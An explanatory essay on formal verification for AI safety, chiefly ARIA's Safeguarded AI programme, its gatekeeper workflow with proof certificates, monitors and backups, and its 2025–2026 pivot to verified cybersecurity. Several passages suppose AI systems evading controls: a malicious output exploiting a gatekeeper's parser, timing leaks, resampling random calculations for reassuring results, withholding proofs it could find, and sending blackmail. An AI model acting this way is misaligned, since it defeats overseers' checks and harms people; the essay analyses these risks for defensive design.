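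One remedy is to test the specification itself. For the list 5, 3, 7, the specification should accept 7 and reject 0, and a computer can check this. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) goes further by combining proofs of AI-written security software with official test cases, trials against other implementations and timing measurements. Timing matters because a program that returns the right answer can still reveal a secret key by taking longer for some keys than for others.

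People can also review the specification more easily if they don't have to read the proof. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project in which most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. Claude helped by displaying each formal statement next to its English version. This made mistranslations easier to spot, but it wouldn't reveal a requirement missing from both versions.

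### From verified programs to a general AI model

A language model also runs as software, but a proof about that software covers very little of the model's behaviour. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and engineers could specify what correct arithmetic means for it. A proof that the program meets this specification would apply equally to a helpful model and a dangerous one, since both can run on the same program with different learned numbers. Proving that the model itself is safe would require a theorem about billions of those numbers and a specification of harmful behaviour, neither of which the software projects of 2026 supply.

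These proofs do strengthen the systems around a model. A gatekeeper, for example, has to read the model's output to check it. If the code that reads the output has a buffer overflow like the one in libexpat, a malicious output might take control of the gatekeeper. A proof like those Claude wrote for the 123 libraries can rule this out, within the proof's model of the machine. Similar proofs could protect the software that isolates a model from the internet or guards its weights against theft. This extends the 2015 agenda's argument for starting with the software underneath an AI system, and it is a realistic use of formal verification for AI safety.

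de Moura calls the soundness of Lean's kernel "AI safety infrastructure". That is a fair description wherever people let an AI system's code run only if it comes with a valid proof. But if the specification covers only the program's results, a hostile system could still write a correct program that leaks information through its timing.

Vericoding could also replace a learned network with an ordinary program in some jobs, such as adding up invoices, but not in jobs for which nobody can write a specification. An agent that is allowed to send messages can do harm using only software that works as specified. For example, it could send blackmail through a fully verified version of Signal.

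## The British Safeguarded AI programme from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. David "davidad" Dalrymple designed it to test the ideas in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in practice. He wanted to show within four years that AI could help run physical infrastructure under a quantitative safety guarantee. By the end of 2026 the programme had a new director, and its new projects were in cybersecurity.

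One of the first uses ARIA had in mind was balancing the electricity grid, which means matching supply to demand at every moment. In Britain this cost £7 billion in 2022/23, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). Saving 1% would be worth £70 million a year, more than the programme's whole budget.

### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple planned to use the most capable AI models available without letting them control anything directly. For the grid, his workflow would go roughly as follows:

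1. AI models help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid, including demand, power stations and weather. The engineers audit it.
2. The people affected discuss how much risk is acceptable, and engineers write the answer as a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout.
3. A training process turns a powerful AI model into a specialised controller that is easier to verify.
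4. An AI model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model, and stores it as a proof certificate.
5. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, checks the certificate. The controller may run only if the certificate is valid.
6. A monitor compares incoming data with the world model while the controller runs. If they disagree, or if the verifier can no longer confirm that the controller is safe, a more cautious backup takes over.

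A certificate can be far shorter than a list of everything that might happen. Suppose a small grid can store up to 20 units of energy and has a blackout if the store is ever empty. Each minute the store gains a unit with probability at least 2/3 (or stays full if it is full already), and otherwise it loses one. The AI model proposes a danger score for a store of $r$ units:

$$B(r) = 2^{-r}$$

An empty store has a score of 1. From any level between 1 and 19, the average score one minute later is at most

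$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,2^{-(r+1)} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,2^{-(r-1)} = 2^{-r}$$

so the score does not rise on average. From a full store it can rise, but on average by no more than $2^{-20}/3$. Now keep the score at 1 after any blackout. The average score is then at least as large as the probability that a blackout has happened. If the store starts with 10 units, the probability of a blackout within a day (1,440 minutes) is therefore at most

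$$2^{-10} + 1{,}440 \times \frac{2^{-20}}{3} \approx 0.0014$$

or about 1 in 700. Engineers call a function like $B$ a barrier certificate, and it is one of several kinds that Dalrymple hoped to support. Somebody has to think of the formula, but the checker only has to confirm one inequality for each of the 20 levels. The bound also grows with time, which helps to explain why Dalrymple asked for guarantees over a limited period.

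The certificate depends on the 2/3 figure. If a cold spell lowers it to 1/2, a store with 10 units will run out after about five hours on average. A monitor could detect the change by counting gains. If the model were right, the monitor would count about 40 or more in an hour, and 30 or fewer less than 1% of the time. After 30 gains and 30 losses, the store would be roughly where it started, so the backup would still have time to buy more power. A sudden failure of several power stations would leave much less time.

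Dalrymple wasn't sure that AI could find proofs like this for complicated systems, so he also planned for a weaker kind of certificate, a record of a randomised calculation that estimates the risk. The checker would confirm that the random numbers came from a public source. Otherwise an AI system could repeat the calculation until it got a reassuring answer and submit only that one.

### Three areas of work

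The programme had three technical areas, each meant to disprove a common objection.

| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Software in which experts who are not mathematicians can build models and specifications |
| Machine learning | A provably safe AI system would not be competitive | A learned controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation and has a proved limit on its risk |
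| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | An organisation that uses one in its daily operations |

The tools had to let models from different fields work together. For example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes electricity demand, so the epidemic model and the grid model should connect.

Besides the grid, Dalrymple listed many other possible applications, including supply chains, clinical trials and mobile-phone networks. He looked for problems that scientists already understood in principle and could measure, but that had too many interacting parts for current methods. Each problem also had to come in small and large versions, so that teams could start with an easy one, and have an existing method to compare the AI system with. These conditions exclude most of the hard cases that critics of guaranteed safe AI had raised, such as predicting what a new molecule does in a human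 body.

The programme would succeed if an AI system improved on both the performance and the robustness of existing operations in at least one narrow field. Fully deploying the system in that field had to be worth billions of pounds.

Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration would change how countries compete over AI. He modelled two players who each choose between unrestricted AI and AI with guarantees. A player who chooses guarantees gets only a fraction $a$ of the usual economic value for $T$ years and the full value afterwards. With his discount rate of 5.33% a year, the share of the total value that remains is

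$$a\,(1 - \gamma^T) + \gamma^T, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{1.0533}$$

In Dalrymple's model, if guarantees take 30 years to develop and AI systems that have them are worth only 3% as much in the meantime, about 23% of the value remains, and both players prefer to race. If guarantees take 10 years and the systems are worth 16.9% as much, about 66% remains, and each player does best by choosing guarantees if the other does too.

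This account usefully explains why the cost of safety matters for international agreements, but its numbers are mostly guesses. Its 50% estimate for the risk of disaster comes from a rule for expressing as little confidence as possible. Dalrymple's own analysis shows that at lower risks, each player can gain by racing while the other holds back, even though both would be better off cooperating.

### The first projects on physical systems

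In August 2024 ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for the first phase of work on applications. The teams would find out what customers needed, collect data, and write models and specifications by hand. ARIA then planned to give about £8 million to two to four teams, which would use the programme's new tools to build products. The most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using one of these products in practice by 2028.

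In one first-phase project, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker set out to give quantitative guarantees for AI systems that analyse business processes (University of Oxford, 2025). They planned to check these systems with PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a mathematical model.

ARIA gives more detail on the results of SAILS, a project led by the start-up HASH on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built a library and mathematical models of the processes, and identified the most promising uses for the gatekeeper workflow. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. ARIA has so far reported no savings or proved limits on risk from the project.

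That is a reasonable outcome for a pilot project meant to prepare for the second phase. But the programme's main claim, that an AI system can run a physical operation better than existing methods and with a guarantee, still had to be tested in the second phase.

### The change of course in November 2025

ARIA had set aside £18 million for the machine-learning area, nearly a third of the total budget. In a first phase, ARIA (2025) offered to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. It would then give the whole £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, with applications due on 1 October 2025.

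ARIA never made that grant. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would "come online soon by default". Shortly before the deadline, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably not select any team. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop the selection immediately, so they stopped it. The £18 million went to the tools instead.

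Part of this forecast soon proved right. Within a year, Anthropic had published AI-written proofs about widely used software, and so had Chaudhuri and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A British non-profit with £18 million would have struggled to keep up with either company at writing proofs.

However, the cancelled area also included work on building models of physical systems from data, estimating probabilities within those models, and training controllers that are easy to verify. The software proofs of 2026 are little evidence that ordinary AI models will learn to do these things by default. Companies have a strong commercial reason to make their models better at code, but less reason to train a grid controller that performs somewhat worse so that it is easier to verify.

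The cancellation also removed a safeguard against misuse. Dalrymple had warned that the machine-learning research could be misused, because a method for making AI follow any specification would also work for harmful specifications. He wanted a secure organisation to do the research, with a board that decided what to publish. Under the new plan, ARIA would release its tools openly, and he hoped that AI companies would use them to train their next models. This should spread the benefits faster, but it leaves decisions about the most powerful models to the companies that own them.

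Dalrymple also suggested a new demonstration, a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Power grids and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires for many of these connections, but now often use the internet. He pointed to HACMS, the American programme of verified vehicle software that the 2015 agenda had cited. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive, although Dalrymple attributed the change of course to the progress of AI.

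### The thesis of May 2026

Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. ARIA dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It let the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few.

ARIA said it also made this decision because, by 2026, it no longer believed that companies might hold back models that could do serious harm. The plan for the physical demonstrations had depended on that possibility. They were supposed to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chatbot.

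In her new programme thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She instead wants to make society more resilient by using AI to build software and infrastructure that can withstand attacks. This work is useful without an agreement, since a water company with a verified firewall is better protected even if every other country ignores the programme. In Dalrymple's game, by contrast, guarantees are the better choice for a player only if the other player chooses them too.

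The tools are also more ambitious than before. Ammann wants large groups of AI agents to build models and proofs together in a shared database. For some changes, an agent would have to prove that the required properties still hold. Suppose one agent has proved that a power line never carries more than 100 megawatts, and another tries to change the rule that sends power through it. The second agent would have to prove that the line still stays within the limit. Each agent would work on its own copy of the database. The system would later combine the copies and, if changes conflict, report which requirement they violate.

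In August 2026, ARIA listed 22 projects on the theory behind the tools, 15 of them still active. The projects are meant to produce a precise, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Many existing languages describe only one kind of system, such as one that changes in steps or continuously. A power grid changes in both ways, since its switches are either open or closed while its voltage varies smoothly. Demand on the grid is also random, and a neural network may control it.

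Ammann acknowledges that the benefit people can get from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". One reason is that the agents would also help write the world models and specifications, and a proof checker cannot catch omissions in these. An uncooperative agent could also fail to produce proofs that it was able to find.

She therefore wants tools that help people examine assumptions, for instance by showing unusual cases that a specification allows. She also asks whether it is safe to assume that leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they do not, a programme that relies on them to build its safeguards would need another method.

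### What the cybersecurity call funded

On 20 May 2026 ARIA announced £20 million for cybersecurity. It planned to pay three to six "blue teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build important software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A separate red team would try to break what they built. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one week of attacks, and one week to study the results and choose the next target.

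One of ARIA's suggested targets involves WireGuard, a widely used method for encrypted connections between devices. A company that uses it needs a program to decide which devices may connect to each other. The blue team would prove that each device can learn about and reach only the devices that the company's policy allows, and that this remains true when the company adds a device, changes a key or withdraws access. For example, after a contractor leaves, old settings on another machine must not let the contractor's laptop back in. The proof would assume that the company gave each identity to the right person, so it would not rule out an intruder getting in by tricking an employee into registering a new laptop.

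ARIA argues that defenders can gain a lasting advantage in this area because a remote attacker can only send data to a program. If engineers prove that no data can make the program violate its specification, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. The argument is good when applied to attacks that work purely through software, but ARIA excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. By the estimates it cites, only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that do not rely on deception or compromised suppliers, so even perfectly verified software would leave most of the cost.

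The red team's job includes finding gaps in the specifications, threat lists and assumptions. The red team can watch the blue teams throughout, so it has more than a week to prepare. ARIA also requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs, which lets outsiders look for omissions.

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. At the planned amounts, eight blue teams would cost at least £20 million and leave nothing for the red team, so either some grants are smaller than planned or the eight projects include the red team. ARIA's *Funding* still invited new blue teams to apply in November. Work was due to start on 1 September, so the first cycle would end in late October and the first major review, after three cycles, would fall in early 2027.

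### Retreat or a new order of steps?

This can be seen as a retreat from ARIA's call for applications in August 2024. In that call, ARIA set verified software aside because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable, and ARIA wanted to change what people thought possible. The programme was meant to tackle physical systems because they were harder. Two years later, ARIA had cancelled the £8 million for physical products and offered £20 million for the kind of work it had set aside in 2024.

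Ammann describes the change as a change in the order of work. She plans to start with ordinary software, then move to programs verified together with their hardware, and then to systems that control physical processes. Her list of possible applications still includes power grids, medical devices, aircraft and robots that work around people. The thesis also keeps the design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, and the theory projects still include work on certificates for systems that involve chance.

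Starting with software makes technical sense, for the reason the 2015 agenda gave. Verified software also gives quicker results, because a red team can attack a program the day it is finished, while it may take months to learn whether a new method works in a supply chain.

However, verifying more software does not produce a guarantee about physical behaviour. HACMS protected a helicopter's flight controls from hackers without proving that the helicopter would fly safely in a storm. Similarly, a verified firewall could keep intruders out of a grid's control room, but the energy store could still run out in a cold spell. To rule that out, engineers need a model of demand and weather, which the cybersecurity projects do not have to produce.

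The timetable also makes a physical demonstration unlikely within the programme, which ends in late 2027. Ammann leaves open whether to invite more applications that year. ARIA allowed 12 to 15 months for the first-phase pilots alone, so a physical project that started in 2027 would have little time to go beyond preparation. "A new order of steps" is a fair description of the plan for the tools, since the theory still covers physical systems, but the programme has retreated from its original goal for the applications, at least until someone else pays for the later steps.

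The retreat is only weak evidence that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds were right about physical guarantees. ARIA stopped because AI was advancing quickly and cybersecurity seemed more urgent, before the programme could show whether such guarantees were possible. It never reported that a serious attempt at one had failed.
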